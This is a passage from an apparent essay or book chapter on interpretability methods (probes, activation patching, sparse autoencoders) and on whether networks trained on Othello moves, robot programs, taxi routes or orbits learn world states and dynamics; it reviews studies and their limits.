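An intervention can also work through a route that the network never normally uses, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first differs between steady and flickering recordings, but later layers ignore it. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero in practice. The states for the two recordings then differ by, say, (1, 0). Patching along the diagonal direction (1/√2, 1/√2) adds (0.5, 0.5) to the state. The second coordinate is now 0.5, so the output changes, even though neither coordinate affected the network's usual forecast.

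It's unclear how often this happens. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common methods push activations outside their normal distribution, which is sometimes harmless. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. These were silent on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100% of the successful interventions along learned directions depended mainly on the planted pathways, at least for pathways that pushed individual units outside their normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes showed signs of a similar effect. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammatical task, but only when the researchers excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal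 from the search. Their detector works poorly when every unit stays within its normal range, so the low figures may be underestimates.

The most general objection is that researchers have too much freedom in choosing what to copy. Patching along a direction assumes that the network encodes the quantity linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the match between network states and the steps of an algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. They obtained perfect intervention scores even on untrained language models with random weights. Intervention results are therefore informative only if researchers restrict the match, and the restriction is itself a guess about how networks store information. An untrained copy of the network is a good control, because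 a method that also succeeds there has not shown that the trained network learned anything.

Even with these problems, an intervention is much better evidence than a probe's score alone. Both examine the network's states, though, and researchers use other tests for its dynamics, meaning whether it moves those states forward correctly. They compare forecast states with freshly encoded ones, or see which rules a network learns most readily from new data.

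### The need for labels

To train a probe, people have to supply the right answers for a set of examples. Patching requires pairs of inputs that differ in some known respect. Both methods can therefore find only quantities that people can already name.

This limits the study of unobserved facts less than it might seem, because the labels don't have to come from people looking at the same observations. In the vault they came from a radio tag, and for smoking and retinal photographs they could come from patients' records. A probe trained on such labels can show that a network represents something that no guard or doctor could see in the picture. Training it requires enough cases where somebody found out the truth another way. Where nobody can, researchers have tried probes for truth in general and decoders that answer in words, but these have problems of their own.

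The limit is much more serious for unfamiliar concepts, since people can't label examples of a concept they don't have. A probe may even hide such a concept. Suppose the predictor has no "screen" variable, but has one for surfaces whose brightness doesn't change with the room's lighting. A "screen" probe might read that variable and score 95%. The guards would attribute the other 5% to noise, though those errors would be the only sign that the predictor's concept differs from theirs.

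### Starting without labels

Other methods look for structure in the activations first and ask what it means afterwards. The most popular is the *sparse autoencoder*, which describes activations using a few features from a large learned list. The idea behind it is that networks represent many more features than they have activations, but use only a few at a time. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

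z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here z is the much longer list of feature values, and f is a function that sets most of them to zero. The second step tries to rebuild the activations from the few features that remain, by adding up one fixed direction per feature. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term is the rebuilding error and the second, the sum of the feature values, discourages using many features at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, rewrote the 2,304 activations in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, as 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time.

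An autoencoder doesn't name the features it finds. One trained on the vault predictor would produce a label like "feature 40,112", a direction in the activations, and the recordings in which that feature is active. Because there are tens of thousands of features, people usually leave the naming to a language model. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which researchers give a language model texts where a feature is strongly active and others where it is weak, and the model proposes what the first group has in common. To check the name, researchers can have a language model mark which new texts fit it, then compare the marks with the feature's actual values. Some of the resulting names are helpful, such as "Byzantine Empire", and others are less so, such as "something that ends in 'it'". For images, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) picks names from a large list of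 existing words.

Either way, the names come from human vocabulary. A feature for an unfamiliar concept would probably get the nearest familiar name, much as the "screen" probe would have found the nearest familiar label. A poor score in the check might reveal the mismatch, but so many features have slightly wrong names that this one wouldn't stand out.

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering "unknown" concepts. They concede that simpler methods do better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. In one evaluation they review, with 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on autoencoder features never outperformed classifiers that used the activations directly. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have specified it in advance, and they note that it may be familiar afterwards. In their example, researchers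 find that surprise predicts how many people click on a headline. That is a new fact about a familiar concept, so the successes they describe are not evidence that networks have concepts people lack.

### How faithful are the features?

Researchers can fully check the features an autoencoder finds only when they know the true features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four designs of autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations. Three designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. As with forecasting, training gives little weight to rare features, so autoencoders may miss ones like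 the flicker.

Researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random versions on real language models. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. The partly random versions did about as well as the ordinary ones on automatic ratings of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on tests of editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). This shows that the usual scores are too easy to achieve, but it doesn't show that trained features are meaningless. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used a fully random list of features as a control in tasks such as matching terms across languages and matching statements in formal mathematics. The learned features did significantly better than the random ones in 16 of 17 comparisons.

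There may also be no unique right answer. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat the task as a problem of identifiability, like the one for hidden states. They note that the same autoencoder can find very different features in the same data if it starts from different random numbers, and that several sets of concepts can explain the same activations equally well. Their framework also covers older methods that split data into independent components or clusters, which have the same problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple case, in which two features always occur together and no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably separate them. If every fake screen in the recordings came with a flicker, "flicker" and "screen" would be such a pair.

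Human concepts don't always correspond to single features either. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features of image models with concepts that people had marked in the images. Allowing several features to stand for one concept gave consistently better matches than pairing features and concepts one to one. This could reflect a mild ontology mismatch, or the autoencoder may have split up something the network treats as a unit.

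### Features that nobody can name

A feature without a name may still make sense to people. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test this by showing people five short texts, four of which activate a feature, and asking them to pick the odd one out. People don't have to say what the other four have in common. On 56 features from a small language model, they picked correctly 65% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

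People also did better on most features than Claude Sonnet 3.5, the language model that took the same test. Paulo and Belrose take this to suggest that the language model isn't finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. But the human judges were the researchers themselves, and the network had only 135 million parameters, so it was unlikely to contain ideas that people couldn't understand.

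If people can pick out the intruder but can't describe the pattern, the feature is a reasonable candidate for an unfamiliar concept. If they can't pick it out, the feature is most likely an artefact or a mixture of several things. To rule that out, one should check that the feature reappears when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start, and that changing it affects the network's forecasts on new data in a consistent way. A feature that passed those tests but that nobody could recognise would be interesting, but it wouldn't establish that the network has a concept people can't learn. The texts in the intruder test were only 32 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and a pattern that runs over several pages would look like nonsense in such short pieces. People might also learn the pattern with practice. The search for chess concepts in AlphaZero went further, since it included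 teaching the concepts to grandmasters.

The table sets out what each method can show about the three grades.

| Method | Unobserved fact | Unfamiliar concept | Unlearnable concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe, with controls | Can show that the activations contain the fact, if labels exist for enough cases | Can't find one, and may mistake it for a familiar concept | Can't find one |
| Intervention | Can show that the forecast depends on the fact | Can test a candidate found by another method | Can show that a candidate matters to the network, but not what it means |
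| Sparse autoencoder or other unsupervised extraction | Can turn up facts that nobody thought to look for, but tends to miss rare ones | Can supply candidates, many of them unstable or artefacts | Can supply candidates, but can't tell them from artefacts |
| Automatic naming | Works if the fact has a familiar name | Tends to give the nearest familiar name | Tends to give a misleading name |
| Intruder test or teaching | Seldom needed | Success shows that people can learn the pattern | Failure is only weak evidence |

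## Do networks trained on sequences represent the state of the world behind them?

Testing whether a network represents a latent state is easiest in a small artificial world, where researchers know the true state at every step. Board games are convenient because a list of moves determines the position exactly but doesn't display it.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but because a disc can flip many times, working out the colours means replaying the game.

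In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square a player can fill (the other four start full). Nothing in the input indicated that the squares form a board or that there are two players. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Another copy, trained on a much smaller set of games between expert players, predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time.

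Memorizing games can't explain this. Othello has four possible first moves, and when the researchers trained the network without any games that began with one particular first move, its error rate was only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong for the trained network, compared with 26.2% for the untrained one. But a probe that flexible might compute some of the board itself from a well-organized record of the moves.

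Li and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the network. They adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then let it predict the next move. They compared its N most probable moves with the N moves that were legal on the edited board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. Each illegal move included also displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means the network made about one mistake in every 17 positions. It did even better (0.06) on 1,000 edited boards that no legal game could reach. The training data contained no such boards, so the network couldn't have learned the right answers for them by association.

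### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read the board almost perfectly when they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", depending on whether it belonged to the current player. The earlier linear probes had failed because of their labels, although their failure had suggested that the network stored the board in some complicated way.

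| Method | Best accuracy per square |
|---|---|
| Guessing the square's most common state at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Probe with a hidden layer, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

The labels matter because a linear probe can't detect whether two numbers have the same sign. Let m be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 if the current player is Black and −1 if it is White. The disc is black exactly when m and t have the same sign, so a network could store both numbers in a form that a linear probe can read, and a linear probe for colour would still fail. The probe could still tell full squares from empty ones. About half of all squares are empty over a game, so identifying every full square correctly and guessing its colour at random would give an accuracy of around 75%, which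 is what the probe achieved.

The new labels also made interventions much simpler. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. This gave 0.10 errors per position, about as good as the earlier method, and erasing a disc gave only 0.02. They also unexpectedly found a direction for discs that had just flipped.

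The two descriptions of the board are equivalent, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them. This is about the mildest possible ontology mismatch, and "mine" and "yours" are natural terms for any Othello player. Even so, the first study missed them and concluded that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the lesson that a model's variables need not be the ones people expect. The researchers knew the true board, so they could tell from a score of 75% that something was wrong. If nobody had known the true state, they might have taken that score for the best the network could do.

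Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests judging a probe by how much of the available room for improvement it covers:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score possible using only some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best score possible using all of it. In Othello the ceiling is 100%, since the moves determine the board. If we set the floor at 61.8%, the score from guessing common states, the linear mine/yours probe covers 99% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and the linear black/white probe covers 35%.

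*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines why Othello networks represent the board. The researchers trained a "myopic" network, in which the activations at each move are trained only for the prediction made there, not for later ones. Probes found a much weaker representation of the board in this network, which fits the argument that networks keep information partly because it helps with later predictions. But the myopic network was also worse at predicting moves and its training was less stable, which could also help explain the weaker representation.

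### Other networks

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of over 20 million random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Models pretrained on ordinary text often did worse than those trained from scratch.

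Yuan and Søgaard compared what the models had learned by looking for a mapping that would align one model's activations with another's. Similarities ranged from 69 to 97%, which they take as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. It seems weaker to me than the interventions, because it compares the models with each other and not with the board. Two networks could agree because both track how many moves have been played. The compared models were also trained on only 20,000 games and still chose illegal moves at least a quarter of the time on random games, so what they shared can't have been an accurate representation of the board.

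### One board or many small rules?

The interventions show that the network uses something like a board, but not how it computes one. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes changing position on this more than once. Mitchell wasn't persuaded by the original study, because its nonlinear probes could have computed the board themselves. Mitchell found the linear probes more convincing, especially after trying with some collaborators to disprove the result and failing.

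In mid-2024, student researchers in a training programme run by Neel Nanda studied how the network computes the state of the board. They found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. Under one rule, if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 count as "yours". This rule is often wrong, but other rules usually correct it. The students conjectured that the network combines many such heuristics and has no compact algorithm.

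Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles. An orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, instead has a simple structure that people can use to answer many questions. Mitchell wants a world model to be causal, abstract and efficient to use, and accepts only that Othello-GPT's representation of the board is causal. A person who understands Othello could play on a 10×10 board, but rules about particular squares wouldn't carry over. Mitchell concludes that claims of abstract world models in language models are "not yet supported by strong evidence".

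One reply is that a transformer may have no better option than to use many local checks. Nanda and colleagues point out that the obvious method, updating the board after every move, would take about 60 layers, one per move, and Othello-GPT has eight. It has to do much of the work in parallel, and parallel computations tend to look like collections of local checks, even in a fast electronic adder that adds correctly. The 10×10 test is also a little unfair to a network whose vocabulary has no tokens for the extra squares.

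The two readings are also more compatible than they sound. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) found that explicit logical rules describe many of the network's units well, mainly in its later layers, while the earlier layers seem to build a representation of the board spread over many units. So the network may use heuristics to work out the board and more heuristics to turn it into moves. It also doesn't always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move on, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. But editing the board representation late in the game still changed the network's predictions, so it was still using the board.

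Mitchell also suggests that people form abstract models because their memory and processing speed are limited, and that machines may be able to rely on huge numbers of specific rules instead. If so, a network's knowledge could be hard to understand because nobody can keep thousands of rules in mind at once, even if each is as easy to learn as the rule about A4.

### Programs in a grid world

Othello moves at least name the squares they affect. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested a case where the text leaves out more. A robot on an 8×8 grid obeys five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training text showed five pairs of grids, from before and after a program ran, and then the program, but never the grids in between.

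A transformer trained on 500,000 of these texts wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new before-and-after pairs. As it wrote, the researchers probed its activations for the robot's direction, its position relative to its starting point, and whether it faced an obstacle. The combined accuracy was 63% for a linear probe and 82% for the most flexible one.

These probes might have learned to run the program from a record of the commands in the activations. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant, worked out where the robot would then have gone, and trained new probes to predict that from the same activations. If the activations held only the commands, the new meanings should have been as easy to learn as the old ones. Swapping left and right lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points for the linear probe and 1.7 for the most flexible one. Thoroughly scrambling the meanings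 lowered it by 10.1 and 6.2.

The drops in probe accuracy are evidence that the network represents the robot's real situation, but they are small compared with what the probes could still learn under the wrong meanings. The scrambled version is also harder in itself, because four of the five commands turn the robot, rather than two. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, so the smaller drops it produces are more reliable evidence.

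### Which parts of the state does a network keep?

A network may have no use for the complete state. Li, Cao and Cheung, whose example of counting objects in boxes came up earlier, distinguish three ways of simplifying a state, from the most detailed to the least:

- Treat two situations as the same only if every action brings the same reward and leads to the same simplified situations with the same probabilities. This keeps everything needed to predict what will happen.
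- Treat them as the same if every action has the same long-run value, assuming the best play afterwards.
- Treat them as the same if the best next action is the same.

In one study's main task, a language model reads a description of objects in a row of containers and has to plan how to rearrange them. Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters succeeded 3% of the time when given only examples, and 88% after further training on the task. Probes could recover from the trained models which object to handle next and its direction. They could barely recover what each container held, and for the containers' names they got only 15 to 20% of the way from chance to a perfect score. In a variant where a previously irrelevant fact mattered to the goal, the trained models encoded that fact.

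However, these probes read only the activations from which the model predicts its next word. The objects' locations could be read almost perfectly from the activations at the words for the objects themselves. A transformer can use the activations at earlier words when it predicts the next one, so the information was still available.

Li, Cao and Cheung also question what the Othello result shows about general world models. They argue that most of the board can be worked out from the full list of legal moves, so a network that kept only what it needed to predict legal moves would have to keep nearly all of the board. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites Othello-GPT among its evidence that language models develop representations "far richer" than their training objective requires. If Li, Cao and Cheung are right, Othello-GPT is a poor example of this, because its training objective requires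 nearly all of the board.

Training data may affect how much of the state a network keeps. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained Gemma-2 9B, a Google language model, to solve puzzles such as stacking blocks in a given order. Linear probes could distinguish valid actions from invalid ones and could read some, but not all, facts about the blocks. Training on random sequences of valid actions generally produced better representations than training on optimal plans, perhaps because random sequences visit more of the possible states. Li, Cao and Cheung found that random exploration didn't necessarily help in their task, so the benefit may depend on the puzzle.

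### Simulators of video games

Some networks learn to simulate a whole video game from recordings of play. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two of them, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each picture into 16 symbols and uses a transformer to predict the next symbols, while DIAMOND generates pictures by gradually removing noise. The true positions of objects came from the game's memory.

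In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND, but its vertical position with only 0.58 and 0.57. Results for both simulators were much better in Pong, which has a simpler picture. The R² for the paddle and the score was above 0.99, but linear probes on the raw pixels did equally well on these. The raw-pixel probes failed completely on the ball, so the networks had made its position easier to read. But in IRIS, nearly all of this improvement came from the compression step, which already reached an R² of 0.83 before the transformer was applied.

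Zhang also shifted the activations along the probes' directions and found that larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations above 0.95. This test is much weaker than the Othello interventions, which checked whether the new predictions were correct. A large enough shift in almost any direction might disturb the predictions, and the test doesn't show that the simulator moved the ball. The ball is also visible in the picture, so it isn't really a hidden state. Its speed would be a better test, since a single picture doesn't show it. Zhang notes that probes on single frames may miss such information.

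### Larger language models

The results are more mixed for models trained on ordinary text. Garg revisited four well-known claims by comparing the probes with what the input text alone would predict. One claim was about the Othello board, and the other three were about how language models represent geography, the truth of statements, and facts about their users. Some claims held up, while the text largely explained others. *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs* (2025) looked for the structures that mathematicians associate with operations such as addition and multiplication. The models stored a good deal of information about the numbers, but the overall results were again mixed.

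As with belief states, language models don't always use everything they represent. Emami and colleagues found that some of their models' activations separated valid from invalid actions well, even though the models' output probabilities did so poorly. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, presented in 2026, tested language models on mazes. The models' written reasoning covered 96 to 99% of the relevant content, but they didn't use it consistently from one question to the next, and their success depended on how the researchers presented the maze. That study tested behaviour rather than activations, and newer models may well do better.

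### What a known state can't reveal

In the random Othello games, the board and the player to move determine the probabilities of all later moves. A person who replays the moves on a real board therefore has everything that could help with prediction. A network might distinguish histories that lead to the same position, but this couldn't improve its forecasts, so its model can't be richer than the person's. A person can likewise run the robot's programs by hand. These experiments are good evidence that networks learn hidden states nobody labelled for them, but their design leaves almost no room for a network to learn a richer model than people have.

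Expert games give a network more to learn, because the players' strategies also affect their moves. Li and colleagues mapped which squares influenced each network's predictions. In the network trained on random moves, the important squares were nearly always the ones that made the move legal, while in the network trained on expert games, many others mattered too. The researchers thought this made sense, since good moves depend on the whole board, but they had no true "strategic state" to compare with the network's.

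## Do networks also learn the right rules of change?

Most of the board-game experiments tested whether a network represents the current state. A network can do this well and still have the wrong rules for how the state changes. Suppose the vault predictor detects the flicker and represents a screen in front of the diamond, but its transition function makes the screen fade over the next few frames. The predictor briefly has information the guards lack. But a guard who had been told about the screen would know that it stays up until someone takes it down, and would soon make better forecasts than the predictor.

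### Encoding before and after a step

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider give a precise definition of a model that gets both the state and the dynamics right. Let s be the true state, a an action, and f the true rule of change, so that f(s, a) is the next state. Write r(s) for the latent state that the encoder produces when the world is in state s, and f̂ for the learned transition function. The world model is *faithful* if:

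- f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state and action, so that the order of encoding and stepping makes no difference;
- r gives different latent states to different true states.

The first condition isn't enough, because a model can satisfy it by representing almost nothing. In one test environment, a robot arm has to reach a stationary target. An encoder that kept only the target's location would satisfy the condition perfectly without representing the arm.

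To measure the first condition, they encode the start of a recorded episode and let the model step forward H times using the recorded actions, with no further observations. They then compare the predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the real observations up to that point. *Latent rollout consistency* (LRC) is the R² between the two, taken over all episodes and all numbers in the latent state. A faithful model scores 100% for every H. For the second condition, they train nonlinear probes to recover the true state.

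The study tested three well-known designs. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn partly from the rewards of the task, and DreamerV3 also learns to reconstruct its observations. LeWM learns only to predict its own next latent state, and a separate planner uses it to choose actions. The tasks were to swing a pendulum upright (Pendulum), do the same with a pole hinged to a moving cart (CartPole), and bring the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher). Each design learned either from pictures or from the true state, given as a list of numbers.

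Models often earned high rewards despite poor latent predictions. One version of TD-MPC2, which received a single picture and the true velocities, earned a reward of 865 on CartPole, nearly as much as the version that received the full state (878). But the LRC of the version with the picture fell from 79.5% after 10 steps to 5% after 30. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the designs solved its tasks by faithfully modelling the environment. That conclusion seems slightly too strong for LeWM. When LeWM received the true state on CartPole, it solved the task with an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps, so it can learn these dynamics when it doesn't have to work from pictures.

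Pictures may be harder partly because a single picture doesn't show velocity. The probes' errors for positions were mostly 0 to 7% of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels, but for velocities they were 3 to 22%. Errors in velocity add up over time. If a model underestimates a cart's steady speed by 10%, then after 30 steps its predicted position is behind by the distance the cart travels in three steps. Supplying the true velocities raised the LRC of TD-MPC2 after 10 steps from 29.6% to 80.8%, though it didn't help DreamerV3.

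A network can also fail when its input is complete. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the pictures with a scrambled version of the state that lost no information. LeWM still solved CartPole after one layer of scrambling but failed after two.

They also tested a CartPole planner with known faults. It used the true simulator as its world model and stored the state without encoding it. When they added random errors to the simulator's steps, probes still recovered the state perfectly (R² = 1), but LRC and reward fell together. When they kept the dynamics exact and used a noisy encoder, LRC collapsed, but reward could stay high. A low LRC therefore doesn't prove that the dynamics are wrong, because a small encoding error at the start can grow over the rollout.

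These results don't contradict the theorem that general agents contain world models. The theorem requires competence at many goals, but the controllers of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 each learned a single task. The parts of the controllers that choose actions may also hold information about the dynamics, and LRC doesn't measure those parts.

### A street map from taxi routes

The best-known evidence that networks can learn the wrong rules of change comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Given the origin, the destination and the turns so far, such as "north" or "south-east", each network predicted the next turn. The networks never received the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some learned from shortest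 routes, some from routes that were shortest after noise was added to the street lengths, and some from random walks.

Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, and a probe identified the current intersection in 91 to 99% of cases. Vafa and colleagues argue that making legal moves is a weak test, and illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. Players can legally drop a disc into any column that isn't full, so a network that ignored the board and chose columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

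The researchers' own tests check predictions further ahead. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. The *compression* score measures how often the network's predictions follow this rule. The *distinction* scores measure whether the network tells different situations apart by the continuations they allow. All the networks did poorly on compression, and those trained on shortest routes also did poorly on distinction. When the researchers drew the map implied by routes from the random-walk network, it contained streets with impossible directions and others that would have to pass above neighbouring streets.

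Detours also caused failures. Without them, the network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its trips legally. When the researchers replaced one turn in ten with the legal turn that the network rated least likely, it completed only 6%. The network trained on random walks handled detours much better, completing 51% even when they replaced three turns in four.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good map in the activations of the same random-walk network. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the encoded position, the network's next move usually changed to suit the new position. They also trained probes to predict which intersection a turn leads to. At intersections left out of their training, the probes were right for 89.2% of legal moves. The network therefore had a largely correct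 record of the streets, which are the rules of change in this world.

Errors occurred because the network sometimes failed to track the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation. When the pattern for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger and lead to an illegal turn. This happened most when the taxi had already made many moves and was still far from its destination, which is very rare in training. The routes used to produce the strange map had a median distance of 32 moves between origin and destination, compared with 9 in the training data.

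The compression test had also pointed to the wrong cause. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes and found that the network represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors arose later, during the continuations. When they artificially strengthened the correct position signal, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of legal trips in the map test rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The compression score was still well below 1, so this fixed only part of the problem.

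They defend only the random-walk network, however. The networks trained on shortest routes really did have poor maps.

| Training routes | Compression score (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy (Beckmann and colleagues) | Legal moves for which a probe found the next intersection (Beckmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
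| Shortest, with noise | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The choice of routes made the biggest difference, probably because random walks include streets and turns that an efficient driver would avoid. The training objective also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also trained the network to predict its own next latent state, and obtained more compact and accurate models from the Manhattan data. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression from training a network to predict several turns ahead.

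### Testing how a network learns something new

A second kind of test gives a network a new task. Anything that learns from a few examples has to guess about cases it hasn't seen, and its *inductive bias* is the kind of guess it tends to make. A network that uses the Othello board as its latent state should guess the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same board.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by giving each board a random label, 0 or 1, and training the network further on 100 labelled sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the same pretrained network each time. The first score is the chance that the network gives the same answer to two new sequences that lead to the same board. The second is the chance that it gives different answers to two sequences that lead to different boards. Both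 are needed, because a network that always answered 0 would get a perfect first score. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure training on Othello hadn't helped. But it did help with more natural tasks. When the researchers trained both networks to predict which colour had more discs on the board, the Othello-trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. That gap is hard to explain if the first network couldn't use the board in new tasks, so the random-label scores probably understate what it had learned.

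Vafa and colleagues also found that the networks tended to confuse boards with the same legal next moves. They suggest that the networks recover only enough of the board to work out those moves. Similarly, the taxi network had similar representations for intersections with the same legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues could still tell those intersections apart, so this kind of grouping doesn't show that the finer detail is missing.

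### Orbits without Newton's law

In the most striking part of the same study, a transformer with 109 million parameters learned from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they gave the network the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

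They then used a program that searches for short formulas to summarise the network's predictions for a larger set of systems. On five samples, which they call galaxies, it returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and none resembled Newton's law. When the predictions came from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

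The changing formulas are better evidence that no short formula fits the network's predictions than that the network switches between laws. Vafa and colleagues take them to mean that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each galaxy. But they describe each galaxy as a random selection of 1,000 points from a single test set, so the galaxies did not differ systematically.

Force is also a flawed test. It depends on the planet's mass, which hardly affects the planet's path because the sun is so much heavier. Knowing the planets' masses would do little to help a network predict their paths, and the paths give it little information for working the masses out. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by supplying two of the true forces from each test orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better. The failure is therefore probably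 real, though it may come from the way they trained the network.

### Kepler's variables or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause and identified three training choices that matter. The first is how the network receives positions. The orbit study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate "word", with nothing to indicate that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. The network had to learn this from the data and did so only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the network's codes for the bins with an R² of about 0.86, and that imprecision makes it hard to compute an accurate distance, let alone a force. In small experiments, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins helped, and so did giving the network the coordinates as plain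 numbers.

With plain numbers, however, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The second change, adding random noise to the past positions during training, fixed this by teaching the network to cope with imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than bins.

The third change was to limit how far back the network could look. Under Newton's laws, two positions are enough to predict the next one when the time step Δt is short:

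x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + (Δt)² F/m.

Here x is the planet's position and m is its mass. The first two terms continue the motion at its current velocity, and the third adds the effect of the force. Linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 from a network that could use only two positions. From a network that could use 100, they recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (about 0.998). The first network resembles Newton's account, and the second resembles Kepler's, in which planets follow ellipses with the sun at one focus.

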